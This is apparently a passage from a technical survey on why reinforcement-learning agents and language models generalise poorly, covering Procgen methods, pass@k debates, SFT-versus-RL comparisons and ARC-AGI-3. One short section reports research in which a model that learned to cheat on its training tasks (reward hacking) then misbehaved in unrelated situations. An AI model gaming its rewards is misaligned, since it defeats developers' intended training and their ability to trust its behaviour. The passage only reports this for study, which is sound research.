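An agent without a memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can guess at random. If it picks label y with probability q_y, it needs an average of 1/q_y guesses when y is correct. Its overall average is therefore Σ p_y/q_y, where p_y is the probability that y is correct. This sum is smallest when each q_y is proportional to the square root of p_y, which gives about 47% for the shirt, 33% for the coat and 19% for the dress. The average is then (√0.6 + √0.3 + √0.1)², or about 2.7 guesses. Guessing in proportion to the original probabilities would take an average of 3.0 guesses, the same as picking each label with equal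 probability.

In training, the agent has no reason to prefer elimination. Once it knows the labels of the training pictures, its first guess is right, and what it would have done after a wrong guess doesn't affect the reward. Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN agent with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that worked by elimination. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN agent did worst on new pictures. Poor exploration can't explain this, because the researchers had given the agent the result of every possible guess for every training picture.

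The DQN agent saw only the picture, so it could not have learned elimination. A language-model agent can read its earlier attempts in the same rollout. DeepMind's AdA could also remember its earlier attempts, and it learned to use them because the hidden rules varied so much between training tasks. Similarly, if every training picture were new, an agent with a memory would make mistakes in training and earn more reward by learning from them. The failure therefore depends on both the objective and the shortage of tasks, and changing either might prevent it.

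The agent should act randomly only where it is unsure, so it is not enough to reward randomness in general, as many algorithms do. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a branching path on which the agent repeatedly turns left or right. The goal is at either the far left or the far right, with equal probability, and a wrong path leads back to the start. The best policy without memory picks the first direction at random and then keeps to it, so it reaches the goal on half of its attempts. If the path has ten turns and the agent also takes each later turn wrongly 10% of the time, it succeeds on 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 19%, of its attempts.

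### Four policies that disagree

As a remedy, Ghosh and colleagues propose LEEP, which uses disagreement between policies as a sign of uncertainty. It trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random sample of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy gives "left" a probability of 90% and another gives "right" 90%, the combined policy chooses each half the time. If all four give "left" the highest probability, so does the combined policy. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one.

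LEEP was tested on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had shown a large generalisation gap. After training on 200 levels, it scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. It did at least as well as PPO on the training levels. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, which didn't happen with LEEP.

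Having four policies accounted for only part of the benefit. In Maze, four policies without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, and LEEP did worse when it averaged the policies' probabilities instead of taking the highest. These results fit the theory well, but Ghosh and colleagues report the scores only as curves, and they chose the penalty's strength using Maze. They also describe four policies as a crude approximation to all the versions of the environment that might be true.

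### Value estimates that memorise levels

In games, PPO's policy and value function usually share most of one network. Raileanu and Fergus argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this sharing causes overfitting, because predicting reward takes more information than choosing an action.

They give the example of two levels of *Ninja*, a Procgen game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal to its right. Apart from their colours and backgrounds, the levels begin in the same way, and the agent should move right in both. But a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one and 50 to finish the other. They discount future reward by 0.1% per step, so the opening screen is worth 10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 points in the short level and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51 in the long one.

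The end of the level is off the screen, so the network can predict both values accurately only by recognising the level, for example from its background. If the policy uses the same internal features, it may also depend on the background.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs that agents memorise values. In an agent trained on 200 levels, the predicted value rose almost linearly as the agent moved through a level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many steps were left. The predicted value of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. In most games, agents trained on more levels predicted value less accurately but played new levels better. This correlation is weak evidence that memorising values harms the policy, because training on more levels would make values harder to memorise and improve play on new levels even if memorised values had no effect on the policy.

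Earlier researchers had found that when the policy and value function use separate networks, the policy learns very little. The signal from reward alone is too sparse and noisy, and learning to predict value gives the network useful features. In their method, DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained a separate value network and had the policy network predict the advantage instead, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage of moving right is about the same in a long level as in a short one.

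A second version, IDAAC, trains another network to predict which of two moments in a rollout came first from the policy network's features for each. It also trains the policy network to make this prediction impossible, which removes information about how much of the level is left.

Across the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and ten runs per game, IDAAC scored 64% higher than PPO on new levels and 32% higher on the training levels. DAAC did almost as well, at 62% and 31%, so the extra network contributed little. Two games, BigFish and Plunder, raise the averages a lot, because IDAAC scored more than four times as high as PPO on their new levels. In the median game, the improvement was about 36%, based on the published scores.

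A further comparison supports the explanation more directly, because the separated policy network did worse on new levels when it predicted value instead of advantage. But it also did worse on the training levels, so some of the benefit of predicting advantage comes from faster learning rather than less overfitting. PPG is another method that keeps policy and value training largely apart, though its developers were only trying to make agents learn faster. In the same tests, it beat PPO by 52% on new levels and by 45% on training levels.

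GRPO has no value function, so this problem can't arise in the language models trained with it.

### Exploration that visits too few states

An agent that has found a good route through a level has little reason to explore the rest of it, even though another level might require what it would have learned there. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates this with a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach the next corner along the same edge. In the test, it has the same goal but starts in a corner on the opposite edge. The agent keeps a separate reward estimate for every move from every square, so it can't use what it learned on some squares to make guesses about squares it hasn't tried.

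Jiang and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with two kinds of exploration. An ε-greedy agent makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise takes the best move it knows. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such agents may take exponentially long to explore an environment. The other kind of agent takes the move a with the highest value of

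Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward for move a in square s, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried that move there, t is the total number of steps so far, and c sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is largest for moves that the agent has rarely tried.

Both agents quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route. The ε-greedy agent did much worse, even with the best of ten settings (90% random moves), and its results varied widely between runs. Two other methods with simple exploration did better than ε-greedy Q-learning, probably because they learned from whole rollouts rather than one step at a time, but they still did worse than the agent with the bonus.

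A similar problem arises in BigFish, where the agent eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones. If food is always above the agent at the start of training, the rule "swim up" works as well as "eat the small fish and avoid the big one". An agent that keeps swimming up may never learn what happens when a big fish is there instead, whereas an agent that tries other routes meets big fish from several directions.

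Jiang and colleagues developed EDE to explore games with too many screens to count. It trains five value estimators and gives an action a bonus when their estimates differ, which suggests a lack of experience. A reward can also be hard to predict because the agent can't tell which level it is in, and more visits won't change that. EDE separates the two kinds of uncertainty by having each estimator predict a range of possible rewards instead of an average. Basing the bonus on both kinds lowered scores considerably.

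After training on 200 Procgen levels, EDE achieved almost three times the median score of QR-DQN, a similar method with ordinary exploration, on new levels. In Crafter, a survival game, replacing only the exploration method of another agent raised its score from 4.3% to 11.7%. But Crafter generates a new world for every attempt and has no separate test levels, so the higher score shows that the agent learned better without showing that the gap between training and test performance shrank.

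Jiang and colleagues also tried telling a Q-learning agent which training level it was in. This didn't raise its training score, so they conclude that partial observability is probably not the main obstacle to training. Ghosh and colleagues' argument is about new levels, where knowing the level's number wouldn't help the agent, so this result doesn't count against it.

EDE changes the algorithm, but it works by giving the agent more varied experience, which changing the training tasks can sometimes do too. In the grid, starting the agent in a random square each time would probably have solved the problem. But an agent can explore only what its training levels contain, so in CoinRun it would never have found a coin in the middle of a level, however much it explored.

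### Better algorithms compared with more levels

The next table gives average scores on the training levels, then on new levels, for eight of the 16 Procgen games. All agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 6.1 / 5.2 | 24.6 / 23.3 | 8.2 / 4.9 |
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 21.8 / 18.5 | 27.5 / 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 / 1.6 | 4.9 / 3.2 | 15.9 / 13.3 |
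| CoinRun | 9.4 / 8.6 | 9.8 / 9.4 | 6.6 / 6.7 |
| Climber | 6.9 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 8.3 | 10.0 / 5.7 |
| Miner | 11.7 / 8.4 | 11.5 / 9.5 | 1.1 / 0.7 |
| Heist | 7.1 / 2.5 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 7.2 / 1.5 |
| Maze | 9.1 / 5.5 | 6.4 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 3.4 |

Some of the largest gains have little to do with generalisation. In Plunder, PPO had barely learned the training levels. IDAAC scored much higher on both training and new levels, so the gap stayed at about one point. In Maze, PPO had a large gap, which IDAAC narrowed almost entirely by doing worse on the training mazes. CoinRun is a better example of an algorithm improving generalisation, since IDAAC scored as highly on new levels as PPO had on its training levels.

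EDE did about as well as IDAAC on average across the suite, but it beat PPO on new levels in only eight of the 16 games. In Climber, its training score was 3.1 points higher than PPO's, but its score on new levels was almost the same. EDE differs from PPO in much more than exploration, so comparing it with QR-DQN is a fairer test of the exploration method.

Jiang and colleagues compared seven algorithms based on PPO and found that in many Procgen games, the algorithms that scored higher on training levels also scored higher on new levels, by about the same amount. They conclude that learning the training levels is still the main difficulty in these games. If so, a better algorithm will often raise test scores without reducing the gap between training and test performance.

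Adding levels has a more direct effect on the gap. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on different numbers of levels, from 200 to 10,000, and in most games its scores on new levels rose as the number increased. They report these results as curves, so the improvement is hard to compare exactly with IDAAC's. But they say 10,000 levels are enough for PPO to generalise in most of the games, and treat that agent as an upper bound for methods limited to 200 levels. As a rough comparison, going from 500 to 4,000 levels in OpenAI's CoinRun experiments almost closed the deeper network's gap, whereas IDAAC halved PPO's smaller gap in Procgen's CoinRun.

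The evidence from Procgen therefore favours the data-diversity explanation for new levels of the same game. Better algorithms partly make up for a shortage of levels, which is useful when levels are hard to obtain. But none of these studies added levels until more stopped helping and then closed a remaining gap with a new algorithm. The evidence also leaves open how the methods would compare on a new game, where thousands of levels from the old one might not help.

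### Whether any algorithm could generalise

An agent may be unable to learn to generalise between environments in a reasonable time, even when they are similar. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) studied how many times an agent has to query its training environments to find a policy that works in all of them. They proved that this number can be impractically large in the worst case, even when the environments have very similar rules and rewards and share at least one optimal policy, a condition they call Weak Proximity.

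In the proof, the agent can find a simple optimal policy for any single environment quite efficiently. It can also use a simulator to see what would happen after any action in any situation, so better exploration would not help. The hard part is finding one policy that suits all the environments. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an agent need not know which version of the environment it is in if a single policy is best in all of them. The proof shows that such a policy may be too hard to find even when it exists.

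Malik and colleagues also prove that a stricter condition, Strong Proximity, is enough for efficient generalisation. Their negative result concerns the worst case, so it provides little evidence about how often environments such as web shops or calendars are that difficult. But a failure to generalise isn't necessarily caused by the particular algorithm used, since no algorithm can succeed efficiently on every set of environments that looks suitable.

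### What benchmark rankings show about transfer

*RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, 2026) argues that better algorithms than PPO may well exist but researchers can't identify them. This could explain why developers still use PPO even if the learning algorithm is a large part of the problem. Hardly anyone cares about a score on Atari games for its own sake. Researchers who report one are implicitly claiming that their method will also help with some other problem, which they don't specify, and a benchmark gives very little evidence for that claim. Readers therefore take the idea from the paper, ignore its results and keep using PPO, which has already worked in games, robotics and language models.

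According to Vinitsky, new methods have become standard mainly when they came with a widely noticed success. His examples include GRPO and predicting a distribution of rewards, the technique behind QR-DQN and EDE. He adds that any of them might be a step backwards on the next problem. PPO's record is open to a similar objection, because a method that most people use will have many successes, and few of the projects that used it also ran a rival algorithm on the same problem.

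The Procgen results support his doubts about rankings, because the methods rank differently even across games in one suite. EDE scored four times as high as IDAAC on new levels of Dodgeball, but in Miner it scored 0.7 and IDAAC 9.5. Jiang and colleagues had tuned EDE only on BigFish, one of the games where it did best. Someone who had seen only the BigFish and Dodgeball results would have picked the wrong method for Miner, even though it has the same screen size, controls and training budget. Predicting from such scores which algorithm would help a language model transfer from web-shop tasks to calendar tasks is harder still.

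Vinitsky mainly suggests testing each algorithm on a very large number of environments and adopting changes that improve the overall ranking. This would take a lot of computing, since even 50 runs can be too few for a statistically sound comparison, and the studies of LEEP, IDAAC and EDE used between five and ten. Faster simulators would reduce the amount needed. But he accepts that they would favour algorithms that need a lot of experience and little computing per step, and that the environments would still be substitutes for the problems people want to solve.

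## Explanations in how reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

Unlike the game agents, a language model starts reinforcement learning with a policy that already gives some probability to a wide range of answers, good and bad. Several researchers argue that training mostly shifts probability among those answers and adds few new ones. If they are right, a model's skill on new tasks depends largely on what it could do before reinforcement learning, and training in a new environment helps only if the model already succeeds there sometimes.

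### Learning from its own attempts

Under GRPO, a model trains on a correct answer only if it generates one. Suppose it solves a task in 0.1% of attempts and makes eight attempts per group. The chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of groups, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the task. The table gives the share of groups with at least one success for other cases.

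| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5% |

Larger groups help, but each attempt takes computing time. *BroRL* (2025) recommends them for the additional reason that, in its simulations, small groups sometimes lowered the total probability of correct answers and large groups prevented this.

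Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, turned the idea into a theorem. They considered an objective that rewards correct answers and subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model q. With rewards of 0 or 1, the policy that maximises it is

π*(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β),

where R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to task x. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, a = exp(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the base model solves the task with probability Q, the best policy solves it with probability

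aQ / (1 − Q + aQ).

With a = 100, for example, a success rate of 10% rises to 92%, 0.1% rises to 9%, and 0.001% rises to only 0.1%. A success rate of zero stays at zero.

The theorem is less restrictive than it sounds, because language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly zero and the factor *a* can be very large. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) sets β to 0.05. Taken at face value, that makes *a* about 485 million, enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a million to 99.8%. In practice, the model would almost never write that answer during training, so the obstacle is the lack of signal shown in the table.

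The theorem also treats each task separately, but a network uses the same weights for all tasks. Training on easy tasks can therefore make success on harder ones more likely, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

Ni and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what pretraining had contained. The networks transformed short strings of characters, either by replacing each character according to a fixed code or by moving the first character to the end. Networks pretrained only on repeating one operation scored 0% on tasks that combined the two, and GRPO on the combined tasks did not help. When combined tasks made up 2.5% of pretraining, the networks solved 75% of them before GRPO, which added up to 10 points.

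One result doesn't fit the conclusion that GRPO requires earlier training on the same kind of task. A network pretrained on two- and three-step tasks scored 0% on one-step tasks, but GRPO on one-step tasks raised its score by about 6 points. The network had already learned the necessary skill as part of the longer tasks.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, got larger gains from reinforcement learning than Ni and colleagues did in a similar set-up. They pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO to train them on problems with 11 to 14, which the base model could sometimes solve within 128 attempts. This raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on problems that were too easy or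 too hard did not bring the same gains, so reinforcement learning can apparently extend a model's abilities when it starts with problems the model only sometimes solves. They used 200,000 samples for GRPO, compared with Ni and colleagues' 1,000, which may explain some of the difference in results.

### Choosing among existing strategies

Krishnamurthy and colleagues examined what a model learns in such training by giving a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems in an invented notation, so that it could not rely on familiar sums. Some problems asked for the result of a list of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could work forwards through the operations, which suits the first type, or backwards, which suits the second.

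They fine-tuned three copies on worked examples with 2 to 5 operations, then trained each copy with GRPO on problems with 6 to 9.

| Strategy in the worked examples | Score after SFT, 2–5 operations | Score after GRPO, 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Either, chosen at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

The third copy had picked a strategy at random, and reinforcement learning taught it to pick the one that suited the problem. All three copies had the same algorithm and reinforcement learning data, so the difference came from the strategies in the SFT examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any run. Reinforcement learning made the models better at carrying out strategies they already had, but only when the problems were harder than those in the SFT examples.

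This was one small model with two strategies, and a longer run might have produced a third. But a similar dependence on the starting model appears with ordinary benchmarks. In Ni and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 31.2 points on a mathematics test and 5.2 on a pharmacology test. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.4 points on the mathematics test and 16.7 on the pharmacology test. Differences in pretraining coverage would explain the reversal, though neither model's pretraining data are public.

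### Whether training adds abilities

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only selects among abilities the base model already has comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

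An invented example shows how training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256. A base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training changes these rates to 80% and 0.1%. The average pass@1 rises from 11% to 40%, but the average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%, because the trained model will probably fail to solve B even in 256 attempts.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard school mathematics problems, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved. They also found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

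They then tried six algorithms on the same data, including PPO and GRPO. On new problems of the same kind, each trained model's pass@1 was 42.6 to 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256, so the choice among these algorithms hardly mattered. But all six learn from the model's own answers, so this result is little evidence about methods that don't. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

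Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a proof that every gain in pass@1 makes success on some task less likely. Liu represents a policy as a set of strategies with weights w_j that add up to 1. If strategy j solves task x with probability q_xj, the chance of solving x is

p_x = Σ w_j q_xj.

Training makes the model more likely to use strategies with high average success across tasks and less likely to use the others. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain tasks, the trained model must do worse on some of those tasks. If the hardest tasks depend on strategies with below-average success, the base model must also outperform the trained one when both get enough attempts per task (a large enough k).

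The proof depends on using the same weights for every task. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' third copy learned to read the problem before choosing, and it succeeded more often on both types. Liu accepts that the trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every task, and choosing according to the problem can be such a strategy. So the theorem explains how a loss can happen but doesn't show that it must.

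### Agents with many turns

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might let models learn something new. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), using questions that require two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions, some of this type and some of a simpler type. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-search questions, the base model solved 77 and the trained model 81.

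Zhai and colleagues conclude that training enlarged what the agent could do, but the evidence is weak. The trained model solved five questions that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems held out of training, each model solved three that the other missed. Even if the base model solves a question in 1% of attempts, it will fail all 64 attempts about half the time, so failing them all does not show that it cannot solve the question.

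In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a more consistent advantage. In programming, database, tool-use and grid-world tasks, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Zhu and colleagues then put a base model and its trained version in identical situations and compared their next actions.

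| Measure | Programming | Grid world |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an inserted mistake | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Base model's final success after such a mistake | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's final success after such a mistake | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes but no better at ordinary steps. Recovering takes extra turns, so the model's advantage shrank or reversed when Zhu and colleagues limited the number of turns.

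These results make the dispute partly a matter of definition. Suppose an agent is certain to make a mistake at ten points in a task, and the base model recovers from each mistake 40% of the time. It will finish the task in 0.01% of attempts. If training raises each recovery rate to 80%, the agent will finish in 11%. Training has only made existing actions more likely, yet it produces complete rollouts that the base model would almost never produce. Zhu and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. The base model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained model's individual actions than to its own, but the trained model's successful rollouts were far more probable under the trained policy than under the base policy.

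The comparison in *KARL* (2026) does not prove, as the report claims, that training gave its search agent new abilities. The trained agent scored higher with two attempts than the base model did with 16, but Yue and colleagues' base models often needed many more than 16 attempts to catch up. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a large lead on factual questions up to 64 attempts, which then narrowed towards 256. Reinforcement learning had mostly made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already knew.

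### Ways past the limit

Models may also acquire new abilities by combining old ones, and this depends heavily on the training tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and the models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill but usually failed when a problem needed two. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined problems in pairs, so the model needed the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 73.7%, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

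A game can also require such combinations, so that nobody has to join problems by hand. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and find arithmetic expressions of forms they had not practised. Both results support the data-diversity explanation, at least for generalisation to harder problems of a similar kind.

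Changing the feedback can work too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a small Qwen model produced only about 0.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning failed to teach the behaviour when only complete success earned a reward, but with partial credit the model produced it nearly half the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher to guide the model on problems at or just beyond its limit before reinforcement learning, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256.

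Partial credit and teachers therefore remove much of the limit that Yue and colleagues found. This supports a version of the algorithmic explanation in which models generalise poorly because they learn only from complete successes that they have to find alone. However, most of this evidence concerns harder problems in the training domain, and a higher pass@256 in mathematics doesn't show that a model will cope better with an unfamiliar web shop.

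### Less variety and little information

As a policy concentrates on fewer answers, its entropy falls. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option, and it is zero when the policy always picks the same one. Cui and colleagues summarised the relation between entropy and the average score R as

R = b − a exp(H),

with constants a and b for each training run, a formula that Liu derives as a special case. If a is 0.3 and b is 1, for example, the score is 18% at an entropy of 1 and 51% at 0.5. It can't exceed 70%, which it reaches when the entropy is zero. By then all attempts at a task are alike, so learning stops. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

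Entropy collapse could explain why trained models lose their advantage when they get many attempts, since repeating the same answer is useless. But it seems to be only part of the reason. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Training with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy gave about the same pass@1 as training without one, but a much lower pass@128.

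Another possible weakness is that a reward carries little information. Toby Ord compares it with pretraining in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Each token of text gives a model at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole rollout, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the rollout is 10,000 tokens long and 0.000001 if it is a million. Ord puts the overall disadvantage at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

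A reward carries a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model solves a task in 0.1% of attempts, each reward carries about 0.01 bits on average. Ord suggests that models trained this way will keep improving at the tasks their developers choose but will pick up fewer unplanned abilities than they did in pretraining, which taught them about subjects as varied as fashion and particle physics.

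He calls this a hypothesis. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and partial credit could raise them. Knowing whether a program works may also be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless comment online. The argument doesn't establish whether the data or the algorithm causes poor generalisation, because a thousand bits from a thousand different environments could teach something broader than a thousand bits from one. A weak signal might also have an advantage, since a model that learns little from each rollout may forget less of what it already knows.

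### Comparisons with imitation

Early comparisons found that RL taught broader skills than SFT, although Ord's argument suggests that SFT might do better because it gives a model a target for every token. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained copies of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by each method, then tested them under different rules. In a card game where players combine four cards to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the models trained with compass directions and were tested with directions such as "left" and "slightly right". The navigation scores are shares of correct steps.

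| Test under the new rule | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, as pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved all four scores, while SFT lowered them. But SFT's score of 1.3% is far worse than guessing among a few directions, so the SFT model had probably kept answering with compass points. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) applies the data-diversity explanation to SFT, tracing much of the failure in tasks of this kind to training prompts whose instructions never changed. With varied prompts and examples that included the reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning.

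*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, by Huan and colleagues, reported a similar advantage for reinforcement learning over SFT when models were trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same design to examine whether the two methods had received equal amounts of data. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO raised its average on 12 tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did worse, but it used only one correct answer per problem, while GRPO used eight answers.

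Hou and colleagues therefore ran SFT on more answers. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as the model had produced during GRPO, SFT came close to GRPO on the other tests. It did about as well when they added 98,000 incorrect answers. SFT did better than GRPO when 90% of the answers came from the model already trained by GRPO and 10% from a larger Qwen model. Hou and colleagues think the larger sets helped because they included more of the rare ways of solving a problem.

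These results weaken the claim that models trained by imitation merely memorise. But most of the answers in the best mixture came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so SFT was partly transferring what that model had learned through GRPO. Some of the transfer may also have come from learning the expected answer format. Almost 80% of GRPO's average gain came from three tests on which the untrained model scored below 25%. On one of these, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained by SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the grader probably couldn't find an answer in most of the model's responses.

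Zhai and colleagues also trained a model by SFT on the same 200 questions they used for GRPO. It solved 73 of the two-search questions, four fewer than the base model. The GRPO model solved nine that the SFT model missed, and the SFT model solved one that the GRPO model missed, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The SFT model had learned to copy rollouts that the researchers constructed, whereas the GRPO model had learned from its own.

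*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld and colleagues) and *Retaining by Doing* (Howard Chen and colleagues) attribute reduced forgetting to this use of on-policy data, answers the model itself generates. A model already finds its own answers fairly likely, so learning from them should require smaller changes than learning from answers written by others. This explanation fits one of Hou and colleagues' comparisons, in which SFT on one answer per problem transferred better when the answers came from the GRPO-trained version of the same model than when they came from the larger model.

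*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticises many comparisons for testing only whether models keep old skills, not whether they gain new ones. Reinforcement learning does not always preserve old skills either, as the losses after GRPO in Liu and colleagues' four environments show. But the claim that reinforcement learning generalises badly needs a comparison, and supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, often does worse on the same tasks unless it gets much larger or more varied sets of examples. If the learning algorithm is the cause of narrow skill, switching to supervised fine-tuning would not fix it.

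### Narrow training with wide effects

Very narrow training sometimes has broad effects. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reported that training on a single problem improved models' performance in mathematics. One problem can't teach a model mathematics, so the models must already have had most of the ability. Training may have made a generally useful habit more common, such as working through each step or giving the answer in the expected form. Ni and colleagues cite a result in which models improved at mathematics even though their rewards did not depend on correct answers.

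Harmful behaviour can spread too. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, reported that a model that learned to cheat on its training tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Selection could explain this. Pretraining text contains many characters who cheat, and they often behave badly in other ways, so rewarding cheating might make the model act more like such a character in general. But training could also have built a new tendency that spread, and the broad misbehaviour alone doesn't show which occurred.

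*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests the mechanism directly. It first uses SFT to give a model several policies, each dependent on the situation, and then applies reinforcement learning to questions with one of two formatting tags. The questions were identical under both tags, but training with either tag reduced performance with the other to zero. Reinforcement learning had selected the policy that earned the most reward under the training tag, even though that policy failed under the other tag.

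This shows that selection can make a model fail at a task it has just practised, but not that ordinary failures arise in the same way, because the researchers built the conditional policies into the model and say that natural failures may look different. The selection account is also flexible enough to explain opposite results. Training on one problem can improve performance on thousands if the selected policy applies everywhere, while training on thousands may not help if the policy depends on a tag that later changes.

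To make a prediction, a researcher would have to know which policies the model contains and what triggers them. Training with both tags would probably have prevented the collapse, if the model also contained a policy that worked under both. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few levels helped greatly, but the researchers already knew that they had to vary its position.

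## How the strongest current models do on unfamiliar tasks

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their largest models on far more tasks than most of the experiments described so far used. If broad training leads to broad skill, these models should do well on unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with computer games in which the player has to discover the rules and the aim. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026, and the best comparable score in September was 62.7%. This rise suggests that today's models transfer at least some of what they learn to new tasks, but the developers have not published enough to show what caused it.

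### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's 135 games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press five keys or an undo button, or click on a cell. No instructions explain what the controls do or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine rules that the player should have worked out by then. Each game is a new environment in the sense used here because its rules differ, although the screen and controls stay much the same.

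The designers avoided letters, numbers and similarities to existing games. They considered two of their own games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. It deliberately made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics. It tests frontier models on 55 of the private games.

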